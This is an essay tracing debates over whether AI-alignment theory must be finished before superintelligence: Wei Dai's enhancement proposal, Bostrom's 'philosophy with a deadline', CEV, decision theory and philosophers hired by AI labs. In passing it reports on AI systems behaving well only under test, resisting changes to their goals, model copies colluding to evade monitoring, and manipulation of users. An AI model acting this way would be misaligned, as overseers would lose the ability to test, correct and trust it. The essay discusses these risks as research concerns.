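Around 2011 Wei Dai described a more detailed alternative to MIRI's plan. Society would use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people with an IQ of 180 or above, and try to delay all significant AI projects until they had grown up and could work on Friendly AI. He did not claim to have invented the general approach. Vinge had listed intelligence amplification as a possible route to the Singularity in 1993, and Shulman had written about repeated embryo selection in 2009.

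Byrnes objected that geniuses already exist and mostly don't work on Friendly AI. More of them would probably speed up everything, including dangerous AI. Suppose the theory needs another 60 years and an uncorrectable AI is 30 years away. If cleverer people double the speed of both, the theory takes 30 years and the AI takes 15, so the theory still arrives too late.

Byrnes considered three ways the extra geniuses might help more than this. They might see that building dangerous AI was a mistake, but he did not think intelligence was closely tied to good judgement about AI. They might make better political and business decisions, but there would not be enough of them before superintelligence arrived, and millions of people are already cleverer than the people in charge. Parents might select embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but the science did not exist yet. In December 2025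 he added that even if it did, he saw no reason to expect parents to choose the personalities that would help.

Byrnes's simple model leaves out the other half of Wei Dai's proposal, delaying AI. In the example, if governments held AI back for 40 years while researchers worked at double speed, the theory would be ready before AI. But the delay would account for much of that result. It would also have to be long, because a child born in 2012 would be only 14 today.

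In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that he did "not assign strong confidence" to the claim that Friendly AI was easier or safer than human enhancement, and that he might change jobs if somebody found a better technique. Wei Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI directly had nevertheless discouraged people from working on enhancement, though he had no direct evidence. Another participant remembered people assuming that nobody else needed to work on it because MIRI already was.

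### Was building it really the plan?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to Wei Dai's first description of the plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". For about a decade, Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers. As he understood their strategy, they were trying to solve alignment, create a public field that could help, and improve the thinking of the people who would make the important decisions. He accepted that MIRI might have been more interested in building an AI itself during its years of confidential research, which he understood much less well.

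Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, pointed to the plans for a pivotal act. She remembered asking at MIRI whether a company could use AI to earn billions of dollars instead, and being told that the act had to be much bigger. Habryka replied that there was a huge difference between trying to take over the world and publishing advice for anyone who was going to build a very powerful AI anyway.

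Wei Dai changed his wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI" and explained that he was talking about a debate more than twelve years old. He thought that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to help build such an AI and the most influential. Yudkowsky had said on video that building a Friendly AI was the Institute's mission, which supports Dai's account for the period up to 2013. Habryka's experience comes mostly from later years, when MIRI's intentions are harder to establish. Habryka said that rereading some of the old discussions had made him more convinced that there had been a real debate, and that human enhancement now looked like a much better bet.

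In a comment on another post, Wei Dai complained that the field still treated a race to build Friendly AI before an unfriendly one as "Plan A". Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of agents, replied that people "absolutely do need to" race, and that they should try to ban unfriendly AI at the same time. Kosoy argued that even if the ban went almost as well as possible, it would only buy time, and the final solution would have to come from technical research.

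A critic compared this to OpenAI, which the critic thought had drifted from making sure that AGI benefits everyone to being the company that builds it. Kosoy said that by "racing" she meant solving alignment as fast as possible with other people's help, rather than beating them to it. So she was racing to finish the theory, whereas Wei Dai had mainly objected to one small group that also planned to launch the AI. The critic still objected to calling the theory work Plan A, because the main plan gets the most money and people, which would leave less for other approaches, such as persuading AI companies to be careful. Kosoy agreed that the two kinds of work sometimes compete, but thought people should fund both because each has diminishing returns.

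## What does Bostrom argue under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline"?

Bostrom argues that some of the best mathematicians and philosophers should put off questions that can wait and work on those that need an answer before an intelligence explosion. The section fills less than two pages of the Oxford University Press edition of *Superintelligence* (pages 255 and 256), and the word "deadline" appears only in its heading. The section gives advice about how to spend a career, and Bostrom comes much closer to the theory-first requirement in other chapters.

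### The Fields Medal remark

A colleague of Bostrom's liked to say that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows two things about the winner: "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't." Bostrom calls this harsh but thinks there is some truth in it.

His reason is that a discovery moves information from a later date to an earlier one. If a medallist proves a theorem in 2014 that somebody else would have proved in 2019, the world gains only five years of having the theorem. Those years may be worth a lot if people use the result at once or build on it in work that is both important and urgent. Otherwise they may be worth very little, however difficult the proof was. The medallist could also have spent the time on something else.

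Bostrom says much the same about academic philosophy. He accepts that metaphysical questions about the fundamental nature of reality may be worth answering for their own sake. But a superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced people, would answer them better than today's philosophers can. The best way to make progress in philosophy may therefore be to leave the eternal questions to more competent successors and work now on making sure there will be some. In a note he adds that he wants only some of the best minds to switch from pure mathematics or philosophy, not everyone to give them up.

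One objection is that nobody can tell which results will turn out to be useful. Number theory had few practical uses for centuries, and then cryptographers built modern encryption on it. Bostrom could reply that a result nobody will use for centuries can wait a few decades for a superintelligence to find it. This reply is good only if an intelligence explosion is fairly close, rather than several centuries away.

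### The test in symbols

Bostrom gives no formula, but a short one captures his reasoning. Let *a* be the date when a result arrives if somebody does extra work on it, and *b* the date when it arrives without that work. The extra work is decisive only if

*a* < deadline ≤ *b*

The deadline is the start of the intelligence explosion, roughly day B in the earlier notation. The result also has to affect how the explosion turns out.

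Suppose the intelligence explosion begins in 2050 (the dates here are invented). At the current pace, researchers won't learn until 2060 how to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself, but a few more good mathematicians could bring this forward to 2045. The extra work passes the test because without it the builders wouldn't have the result in time.

Suppose that philosophers would settle why there is something rather than nothing in 2200, and that a great effort could bring this forward to 2120. The effort saves 80 years instead of 15, but it fails the test because both dates fall after 2050. If the explosion goes well, a superintelligence might answer the question in 2051 anyway, and then the effort saves no time. Work can also fail the test because the result would arrive before 2050 without it, for example if the work only moves the result from 2040 to 2030.

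Nobody knows when the deadline is, so the value of the work depends on the chance that the deadline falls between *a* and *b*. If the explosion is equally likely to start in any of the 50 years from 2030 to 2079, each year has a 2% chance. The mathematicians who save 15 years then have a 30% chance of making the difference, compared with 4% if they could save only two years. Bostrom therefore recommends "elastic" problems, which people can solve much faster with a little more effort. World peace would be highly desirable, but so many people already work on it that a few more would probably make little difference.

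The work can also bring the deadline forward. Bostrom warns against working on problems whose solution would speed up machine intelligence more than it would help people control it. If the mathematicians publish early findings that help somebody start the intelligence explosion in 2043, their finished result in 2045 will come two years too late.

### Advice and requirement

Bostrom first recommends strategic analysis and building capacity. By strategic analysis he means looking for "crucial considerations", arguments that could show that a whole plan points in the wrong direction. Building capacity means finding donors and researchers who take the future seriously. He lists technical safety work later, among a few specific measures.

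People could follow all this advice and still miss the deadline. If every leading philosopher switched to urgent problems and this brought the theory forward from 2080 to 2060, an intelligence explosion in 2050 would still come too early. Bostrom also asks little of the people building AI, only that they express a commitment to safety and promise to do more once superintelligence looks closer. He compares humanity to children playing with a bomb, each with a separate trigger, and thinks the chance that all of them will put it down is almost negligible.

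In chapter 9 (p. 129), Bostrom makes the stronger claim that builders have to put some method of control in place before a system becomes superintelligent, and that the method has to work in the first such system. He thinks the usual approach of testing a technology on a small scale and introducing it gradually would fail, because the system might deliberately behave well in the tests.

In Chapter 12, Bostrom adds a difficulty about when to give the AI its goals. A simple AI may be unable to represent a human value such as happiness, and a superintelligent one may resist any change to the goals it already has. He therefore thinks people can't put the problem off until the AI is clever enough to understand what they mean, because by then it may understand them perfectly and still not adopt the goals they intended. He calls the problem "worthy of some of the next generation's best mathematical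 talent".

Even here, the builders need a working method of control rather than a complete theory. On page 227, Bostrom says they should aim for a reliable design rather than the best possible one, because an imperfect superintelligence with sound foundations could gradually repair itself. He worries less about how the AI forms beliefs than about how it makes decisions, since many different starting assumptions should lead to much the same conclusions once it has enough data. But an AI that gives in to blackmail might see the advantage of refusing only after it has received a credible threat, when it is too late to change. This helps to narrow down what has to come first, but the builders must still recognise which foundations are sound before the AI can help them.

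### Slowing some technologies and speeding others

In chapter 15, Bostrom applies to individual researchers the principle of differential technological development, which he sets out for governments and funders in chapter 14. This policy, which dates from his work in 2002, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In the earlier notation, it means making T earlier and B later. A mathematician can help make T earlier by working on the control problem, or B later by declining to solve a problem that would mainly speed up AI.

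Scientists often object that blocking research is futile because somebody else will do it. Bostrom points out that they almost never say this when they are offered more funding, although the same argument would show that the money is wasted. He is willing to suppose that people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible, as long as research continues. Even then, it matters when they develop each one, who does it, and what else exists by then.

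In 2014 Bostrom also corrected the main weakness of his 2002 argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, which was that it ignored the effect of preparation. He still preferred that order, but he now said that arguments for haste assume superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. He saw strong reasons to expect the danger to fall over several decades, mainly because people would have longer to work on control.

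To decide when delay helps, Bostrom separates "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with the time people spend in a situation. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as crossing a minefield, where moving twice as fast does not reduce the danger. He thinks superintelligence may be a step risk, and that other risks are low enough at present that a ten-year delay would add little danger. Preparation during those ten years could make the transition much safer.

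The distinction also bears on intelligence amplification. In response to Wei Dai's proposal, Steven Byrnes objected that cleverer people would speed up dangerous AI along with the theory. Bostrom had considered this problem in 2014, and accepted that speeding up everything equally would change nothing. But he expected the control problem to depend more on exceptional ability, and AI to depend more on trial and error. In the earlier example, the theory needs 60 years and AI needs 30. If cleverer people work four times as fast on the theory but only one and a half times as fast on AI, the theory takes 15 years and AI takes 20, so the theory arrives first. Bostrom gives reasons to expect cleverer people to speed up the theory more than AI, but no reason to expect a gap this large.

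The principle doesn't always lead to a clear policy, because research on a dangerous technology might itself get people to prepare. Bostrom found an argument of this kind in Eric Drexler's writing on nanotechnology. In this argument, society will prepare only once it takes the danger seriously, which will happen only once a large research effort is under way. An early effort would also progress slowly, leaving more time to prepare, so people should start immediately. Bostrom described this argument without endorsing it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a diagram of the book's central argument hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, applies it to superintelligence and lists it as a reason against slowing down. The argument is much weaker if the early research speeds up everything that follows.

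Delay also has a downside for people who are already alive. Bostrom mostly judges policies from an "impersonal" point of view, which counts future people as much as present ones. In a note, he considers only present people, and supposes that 1% of them die each year and that an intelligence explosion has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If success would give the survivors extremely long lives, it might be worth accepting a 21% chance to have the explosion a year sooner. But most people's own chance of dying in the next year is far below 1%. If another year of work always reduced the risk by one percentage point, most of them would vote each year to wait, and the explosion would never happen, even though everyone wanted it eventually.

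Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes a later paper in which Bostrom studied in more detail what timing would be best for existing people. Giving extra weight to the worst off moved the best date earlier. He also warned that a pause could backfire, for example by driving development underground, and that his analysis did not translate directly into policy.

### When should people do the work?

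A deadline doesn't mean people should do everything as early as possible. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord considered how the value of such work depends on when people do it. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute and had given him detailed comments on the book.

One of the effects he discusses, nearsightedness, is a reason to wait, because people far from a danger can't see clearly what will help. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly expected research to become easier as advanced AI got closer. Other effects favour starting early. It is easier to change a field's course while the field is small, people who improve their skills early benefit from them for longer, and new recruits have time to bring in others.

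Ord also discusses serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. This matters most for a theory with a deadline. If a theory needs eight steps of three years each, and each step depends on the one before, even a thousand researchers would need at least 24 years. To finish by 2050, they would have to start by 2026. If the steps were independent, eight teams could work in parallel and start as late as 2047.

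Ord concluded that people should put more effort over the next decade into setting the course, improving themselves and growing. Bostrom gave similar advice the same year, to begin with strategic analysis and building capacity, and neither recommended rushing to finish the theory. The two were colleagues, so it's hard to say who influenced whom.

In *Superintelligence 29*, one reader argued that researchers who wait to understand human-level AI better might start safety work too late. The reader found Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars partly reasonable, because useful technical work on safety may require that understanding. But people might not notice when such work became possible, whereas they would notice if Mars were getting crowded. The reader suggested that sceptical researchers could name in advance the test result or survey of experts that would persuade them to start.

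In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should take this into account in the mix of projects they pursue together. A 24-year programme is no use if the deadline is ten years away, and a quick fix may be a poor choice if it is forty years away, so it makes sense for different groups to prepare for different dates.

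### Whose idea was it?

Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with coherent extrapolated volition and spends about five pages explaining it. He also credits Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* with two ideas: that an AI should treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, and that it should correct its programmers' mistakes. He thanks Yudkowsky, among dozens of others, for discussions. But he doesn't mention Yudkowsky in chapter 15 or its notes, and he attributes the Fields Medal remark only to an unnamed colleague. The omission doesn't show that he developed the chapter's argument independently, since he says in the acknowledgements that he had too many influences to document fully.

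Bostrom had long held part of this view. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, subtitled "How philosophers could make themselves useful" and written at the London School of Economics, Bostrom (1997) proposed a new kind of philosophy that would aim to make predictions. He argued that rapid technological progress had made many empirical questions urgent, and that philosophers might be well suited to help answer them. He already thought technology could determine which philosophical work was urgent, but he was asking for forecasts, and the urgency came from the general speed of progress rather than from one event that the work had to precede.

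It isn't clear whether Bostrom coined the phrase "philosophy with a deadline". One search found no earlier uses, but it could easily have missed a talk, a mailing list or an old journal.

### What reviewers made of it

In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) thought the book's contribution was to bring rigour to existing ideas, not to offer deeply original ones. This fairly describes how Bostrom used Yudkowsky's work. It fits chapter 15 less well, because Bostrom asked which problems a clever person should leave alone, whereas Yudkowsky had asked what builders needed to know before they started.

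Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reported that most experts expected strong machine intelligence before the end of the century, but warned that such predictions were very uncertain because people don't understand what they mean by "intelligence". That uncertainty makes Bostrom's test hard to apply. If the deadline could be in 2040 or 2140, a researcher can't say with much confidence which problems will still be open by then.

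Some readers remembered the stronger claim. Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, praised Bostrom for setting out what people need to put in place before they create true AI, which in Eden's view does not include today's language models. He thought the fable of the sparrows should have ended the discussion. The fable is about what has to come first, not about which mathematicians should change jobs.

One reader of *Superintelligence 29*, discussing chapter 15, broadly agreed with putting off questions that could wait, but thought that neglected diseases also deserved more research and that money spent on AI safety might soon bring diminishing returns. Another asked whether the violinists on the Titanic should have stopped playing and tried to save more people, and what they should have done if each of them could have saved thousands of Titanics. A third doubted Bostrom's preference for projects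 that look good under a wide range of assumptions, since a riskier project might do more good on average. This reader thought the preference could make sense if people tend to overestimate the benefits of their plans, but noted that Bostrom hadn't made that argument.

One reader rejected the advice completely. This reader thought philosophy had fallen behind other fields, and that the hardest problems in the book were about value and what people mean by the word. Ideally, the reader thought, the world would slow down all of science until philosophy caught up. That would be drastic and would delay cures for diseases. But the reader had identified a real difficulty in separating questions that can wait from those that can't. Philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what is valuable, and the builders of a superintelligence may need at least part of the answer before they switch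 it on.

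## Was the unfinished work really philosophy?

Some of the unfinished work was philosophy. The builders of a Friendly AI would have to decide what counts as a person's real wish and what makes a choice rational, and philosophers had not agreed on either. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid most of moral philosophy and turn much of the rest into mathematics, but Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky had badly underestimated the philosophy involved. Many alignment researchers now run experiments that need little philosophy, although AI companies have started to hire philosophers.

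In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm used examples from moral philosophy to argue that people find it very hard to specify what they want. That makes it hard for programmers to give an AI the right goals while they can still correct it.

### What should the AI aim at?

In 2004 Yudkowsky split Friendly AI into three problems. He considered the first, keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself, relatively straightforward in theory. The second, choosing something nice for the AI to do, was harder. The third and hardest was finding any framework for the AI's goals that did not automatically wipe out humanity. He thought people spent too long on the second problem because it was fun to argue about, and compared them to revolutionaries who plan the victory party before the revolution.

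Yudkowsky still had to propose a goal, and he proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV starts from the difference between what a person chooses and what he wants. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

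CEV applies this idea to everyone at once. In an invented example, Anna and Ben live in a valley that floods. Anna wants to dam the river, but Ben fishes for a living and wants to stop her.

1. *If they knew more.* Both learn that the dam would fill with silt in ten years, and that planting trees upstream would prevent the floods without harming the fish. Anna no longer wants the dam.
2. *If they thought faster.* With another month to think, Ben would realise that the trees would also shade the water and improve his catch, so he wants them too.
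3. *If they were more the people they wished they were.* Ben opposed the dam partly because he dislikes Anna, and he wishes he were less spiteful. The AI leaves out the spite.
4. *If they had grown up farther together.* The AI predicts how years of talking to each other would change them, instead of imagining each of them alone.
5. *Where their wishes agree.* Both now want the trees, so the AI helps to plant them. They still disagree about whether the valley should become a town, and no further knowledge changes that, so the AI leaves the question to them.

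Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of people's preferences to count as well as their number, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also wanted to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a particular future. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to work out, he thought the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

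He intended CEV only as a starting procedure. The AI would use it to work out what people wanted to run instead, and might replace itself with something entirely different. The programmers therefore needed a satisfactory definition of volition, not a perfect one or a complete moral theory. If some moral argument would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, the procedure should find it.

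This postpones much of the philosophy, but the programmers still have to do enough of it to specify how the AI should do the rest. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different satisfactory definitions might lead to different final results. Suppose Ben would become a passionate conservationist if he studied the fish first and a passionate engineer if he studied the floods first. Nothing about the present Ben determines which order the AI should use, and better brain scans would not help.

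Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* argues that AI builders have to deal with evolutionary debunking arguments under a wide range of approaches to alignment. These arguments claim that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that gives people reason to distrust them. For example, people may care more about their own relatives only because ancestors who did so left more descendants. The AI's builders may therefore also have to decide whether a better-informed Anna should stop favouring her children.

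### Why decision theory?

An AI also needs a rule for turning its beliefs and goals into choices. The main rules usually lead to the same choice, but not in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle philosophers have argued about since 1969.

A predictor who is right 99% of the time offers you two boxes. The clear box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left.

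| Your choice | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theorists would take both boxes, because their choice cannot change what is in them and taking both yields $1,000 more whether or not the opaque box is full. Evidential decision theorists would take only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find it full and get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000. The two sides agree on all the facts, so no experiment will settle which is right.

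People rarely meet such a predictor, but an AI might, because others could copy its code and run it to see what it would do. Wei Dai described the old worry that people had to solve decision theory fully before building AGI, or else the AI might give in to threats, rush to commit itself before its rivals did, or fail to cooperate with other AIs.

Suppose one AI proposes how to split some resources, and a second AI can either accept the split or destroy everything. If the second AI considers only the current offer, it will accept 1%, because 1% is better than nothing. A proposer that can predict this will offer 1%. Yudkowsky suggested that the second AI should ask for half and refuse worse offers often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If the proposer tries to keep 80%, the second AI accepts with a probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The proposer then expects to get 50%,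 no more than it would have got from a fair offer. The second AI gets nothing when it refuses, so this policy is worth adopting only if the proposer can predict it.

Yudkowsky delayed publishing his decision theory to test other researchers. According to Wei Dai, Yudkowsky gave hints and the Institute asked some of its people to work out the theory, but none got close until Dai posted a theory that combined his guess at Yudkowsky's idea with ideas of his own. Both men wanted an agent to consider that a copy or accurate model of it will reach the same decision.

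Dai now thinks decision theory became so central to AI safety by a fluke. He suspects that without Yudkowsky, theories like theirs would have been one idea among many. He has seen no official statements about decision theory from the main AI companies, but another researcher told him that safety staff there discuss it privately, for example when considering whether copies of a model might collude to get round monitoring. That is a much smaller concern than having to solve all of decision theory before anyone builds AGI.

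### From philosophy to mathematics

In his November 2013 post *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Muehlhauser explained how the Institute hoped to make progress. For centuries, philosophers argued about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. Muehlhauser thought each part of Friendly AI was somewhere on the same path.

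One example was "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that rational players should cooperate if they know they think alike. Researchers can make this precise by using two computer programs that can read each other's code as the players. A simple program might cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, but then it would reject a program that differed by one harmless comment. A better program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. Patrick LaVictoire and others at MIRI's workshops worked out mathematics of this kind, and Muehlhauser thought it captured most of Hofstadter's idea.

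Muehlhauser warned that people are much better at turning mathematics into engineering than at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. Even perfect mathematics can answer a slightly different question from the one the philosophers asked. His example was Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers said it completely solved the problem of learning from experience. Muehlhauser said that it did not, for subtle reasons, and that a mistake like this could be fatal in the first self-improving AGI.

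Muehlhauser then wrote that this work was, "as Nick Bostrom says, 'philosophy with a deadline.'" *Superintelligence* did not come out until the following year, so people at the Institute already knew the phrase and credited it to Bostrom. Bostrom's book uses it as a heading for advice on which problems clever people should work on. Before most readers could have seen the phrase, Muehlhauser was already using it to make the stronger claim that philosophical errors could kill everyone if people did not correct them in time.

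The causality example is not very reassuring for anyone with a deadline, because the philosophical stage took centuries. Yudkowsky had told Hanson that his next problems would need more mathematics than he had used before. A later commenter disagreed, saying the main difficulties were still philosophical because researchers usually had no idea how to approach a problem.

### Could a small group settle it?

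Wei Dai has blamed Yudkowsky for persuading the field that the philosophy was manageable. In Dai's account, people came to believe that metaethics was solved, that questions about values could wait, and that decision theory was the most important philosophical problem left. They also believed that academic philosophers were not very good at their jobs, and that alignment researchers could solve whatever was necessary along the way. Dai accepts some of the criticism of academic philosophy, but thinks the problems really are hard. He argues that if humanity has few competent philosophers, that is a reason to think it isn't ready for advanced AI and doesn't justify relying on one's own philosophical opinions. He also admits he did not argue against these beliefs hard enough, partly because he benefited from the interest in decision theory.

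The 2004 paper partly supports his account. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that the nature of the question of what to care about was "no longer mysterious to me". But he also said he might scrap CEV in 2005 and would trust a design only as far as he had seen it work. He was confident about metaethics but much less confident in CEV. He also had good reason to be careful about metaethics, since he recalled making "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen and not admitting there was a problem until he was twenty.

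Dai had made his own case in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). He assumed that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and listed the ways he knew of that this might happen:

1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
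3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or runs simulations of people who do the philosophy.
4. Everyone stops technological progress after AI but before settling space, and spends thousands or millions of years thinking.
5. AIs go on accepting correction from their users, and enough users care about philosophy to get it right eventually.

Only the plan to program in the answers requires people to finish all the philosophy before the deadline. A long pause requires them to finish very little of it, but the whole world would have to cooperate. Dai thought something would probably go wrong with any of the five plans.

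A reader who was writing about the post for a newsletter was most hopeful about AIs that accept correction, since people could then use them to help with the philosophy. Dai replied that an AI might change its users' values just by asking questions or making persuasive arguments, and that competition might lead companies to make AIs much better at technology than at philosophy. The reader answered that people already face many of these dangers without AI, and that a correctable AI should make them easier to handle. This is a good answer if the AI's philosophical ability keeps up with its other abilities, which Dai doubted.

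Another reader compared the problem to quantum electrodynamics, which physicists use to make extremely precise predictions even though, as the reader put it, its mathematics is still inconsistent. Perhaps alignment researchers could also succeed without settling the foundations. But physicists can check their predictions by measurement, and nobody has a similar test for a theory of value. Dai thought there was a significant chance that people could have a fairly good future without solving the hard questions, but did not want to rely on it.

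Vanessa Kosoy thought that academic philosophers had lacked the right tools, and that theoretical computer science made the problems tractable. She expected no simple theory of what humans want, just as there is no simple formula for the shape of Africa. But she thought there might be a fairly simple theory of what it means for anything to have preferences, just as there are general laws of how continents form. A critic replied that such a theory would leave out everything that made people care about the question. I think Kosoy is right that computer science has clarified some questions about agents, but a general theory of preferences would still not settle what two people should do when their preferences conflict.

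A limited first system, such as the task AI that MIRI came to favour, might need decision theory but not much ethics. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* similarly recommends that the system's builders hand the long-term questions to a good decision process instead of answering them, and that they not rush once the immediate danger has passed.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude, also thinks people can leave most of the philosophy until later. An AI doesn't need a sophisticated theory to recognise that people object to it killing everyone or lying about its motives. But Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. A superintelligent AI would constantly have to explain things to people, and somebody has to say where explanation ends and manipulation begins, including in cases that people can't follow. This question is hard to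 postpone, because people would then be answering it with help from AIs that could already manipulate them. If Carlsmith is right, some philosophy has a deadline, but far less of it than Dai feared.

### Experiments on trained models

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, described a very different kind of research in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). His team's best overall measure of alignment was automated auditing, which uses three AI models. One model, the auditor, puts the model being tested in a situation such as an imminent shutdown and tries to get it to misbehave. A third model judges what happened. The researchers use the results to change the training, then test the model again.

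Leike reported that Anthropic's models had become much more aligned on this measure between May and November 2025. Simple changes to the training data had reduced one serious problem, harmful behaviour by models acting as agents, to "essentially 0" in his team's tests. To make this progress, researchers needed only to recognise bad behaviour, and did not need a theory of value or an answer to Newcomb's problem.

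He described this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He said aligning a superintelligence was still an unsolved problem. He planned to build an AI that was as good as people at alignment research and more trustworthy, and have it work on that problem. In the notation of the earlier sections, AI would do much of the work needed to reach T, and people would have to keep it correctable while it did so.

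Wei Dai contrasted Leike's optimism with events soon afterwards on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents talked as if they were plotting evil. They may have been playing a role, but Dai took it as a sign that their training did not carry over well to unfamiliar settings. Carlsmith connects this problem with philosophy because philosophers test how a concept such as honesty applies to strange new cases, and an AI has to do the same whenever it meets a situation its training did not cover.

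Even CEV has survived in this experimental work, though only as a way of comparing minds. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, considers whether to prefer the CEV of the model Claude 3 Opus or that of a median human, and finds the choice close. Yudkowsky proposed CEV as something for programmers to build, but here it is a thought experiment about an already trained model.

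### Philosophers at AI companies

Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) described several philosophers whom AI companies have hired. Amanda Askell moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2021 and works on how Claude behaves. Carlsmith joined her in 2025. Iason Gabriel leads work on AI and morality at Google DeepMind, which also hired Henry Shevlin to study machine consciousness, people's relationships with AI, and readiness for AGI.

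Much of the work philosophers do at AI labs concerns rules for current products. An Economist article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, described the 78-page constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. Askell led the work on the constitution, which includes many deontological rules. These forbid acts such as lying even for a good cause. Other companies rely more on consequentialism, which weighs harms against benefits. The article also reported that training in Socratic questioning can make models flatter users less.

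Semafor applied Bostrom's phrase to this hiring, reasoning that AI needs values that fit humanity's as it becomes more powerful, so people urgently need to establish what humanity's values are. This is close to the claim that part of the missing theory is philosophy, but it differs from Bostrom's argument in two ways. Bostrom's deadline was an intelligence explosion, while Semafor mentioned only the growing power of AI. Bostrom also wanted philosophers to put off any question that could wait until after the explosion, but Semafor's reasoning would count almost any philosophical work on AI as urgent. In addition, CEV, which Bostrom explained at length, was meant to spare programmers from having to establish humanity's values before switching the AI on.

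Some of the companies' work would pass Bostrom's test better than the rest. If a chatbot flatters its users, customers will complain and somebody will probably fix it, even without a philosopher's help. Companies can also revise a constitution every year, as long as their models still accept the changes. But nobody can count on complaints to reveal that a superintelligent AI is manipulating people, so an early answer to Carlsmith's question could matter much more.

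Critics suspect that the companies want the philosophers mainly for show. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reported this charge of "ethics-washing" and the worry that philosophers may find it hard to criticise a company that pays them. In El Destape's *Los filósofos escriben el "alma" de la IA*, the Chilean philosopher Camilo Pino said that companies hired most of the philosophers for ethics-washing and gave them technical aims, such as getting chatbots to recognise what they don't know. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the companies were hiring good people who "probe the issues", not publicists.

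The philosophers have had some influence. According to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, Google trains its models not to pretend to be people partly because of Gabriel's work. That is more than Google could expect from its earlier outside ethics council, whose unpaid members were to meet four times a year and give advice its researchers could ignore. But changing how a product behaves is very different from delaying it. Akyol (2026) argues in *Thinkers Into Hinkers* that philosophy's essential contribution is to challenge an institution's objectives, and that ethical audits cannot replace this. Under the theory-first requirement, somebody must also be able to stop the launch if the philosophy isn't ready.

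### Could AI systems do the philosophy?

If AI could do the remaining philosophy, people might meet the deadline without finishing it themselves. Researchers have already automated some alignment work. In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to train models out of common faults such as deception and flattery. The agents' best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers. The agents could tell whether a method worked from its score on a safety test.

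Philosophy has no such score. Leike reported that his team spent much of 2025 working on "fuzzy" tasks, where it is hard to say what a good answer is, and made little progress. *Towards the operationalization of philosophy and wisdom*, an entry in a competition on automating both, argues that nobody has defined either well enough to judge whether an attempt has succeeded. A commenter on Leike's post added that human scientists catch one another's errors because they make different ones, but many copies of one model may all make the same subtle mistake.

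*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) described Pensatura, a prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have built to provide "philosophy on demand" for people making important decisions. It splits a philosophical question into tasks for AI models, which look for sources, develop arguments and consider objections. It records the premises of each argument and how they are supposed to support the conclusion, so that later work can challenge them. It can also check some arguments with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Clay and Ontiveros have started with philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a company should give a system that helped to design its own tests.

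Lean can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true, and most disputes in ethics are about the premises. Clay asked philosophers to help work out what would count as success, so he has not solved this problem either. Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy site that published the post, called it an interesting experiment but doubted that philosophy is mainly about producing answers.

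Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, discusses whether AIs' philosophical ability will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. One reader of Carlsmith's work thought that if AIs became better than people at most things but stayed bad at philosophy, it would probably be too late to stop. The reader could see no way out unless the AIs themselves realised that they were bad at philosophy and understood why that mattered.

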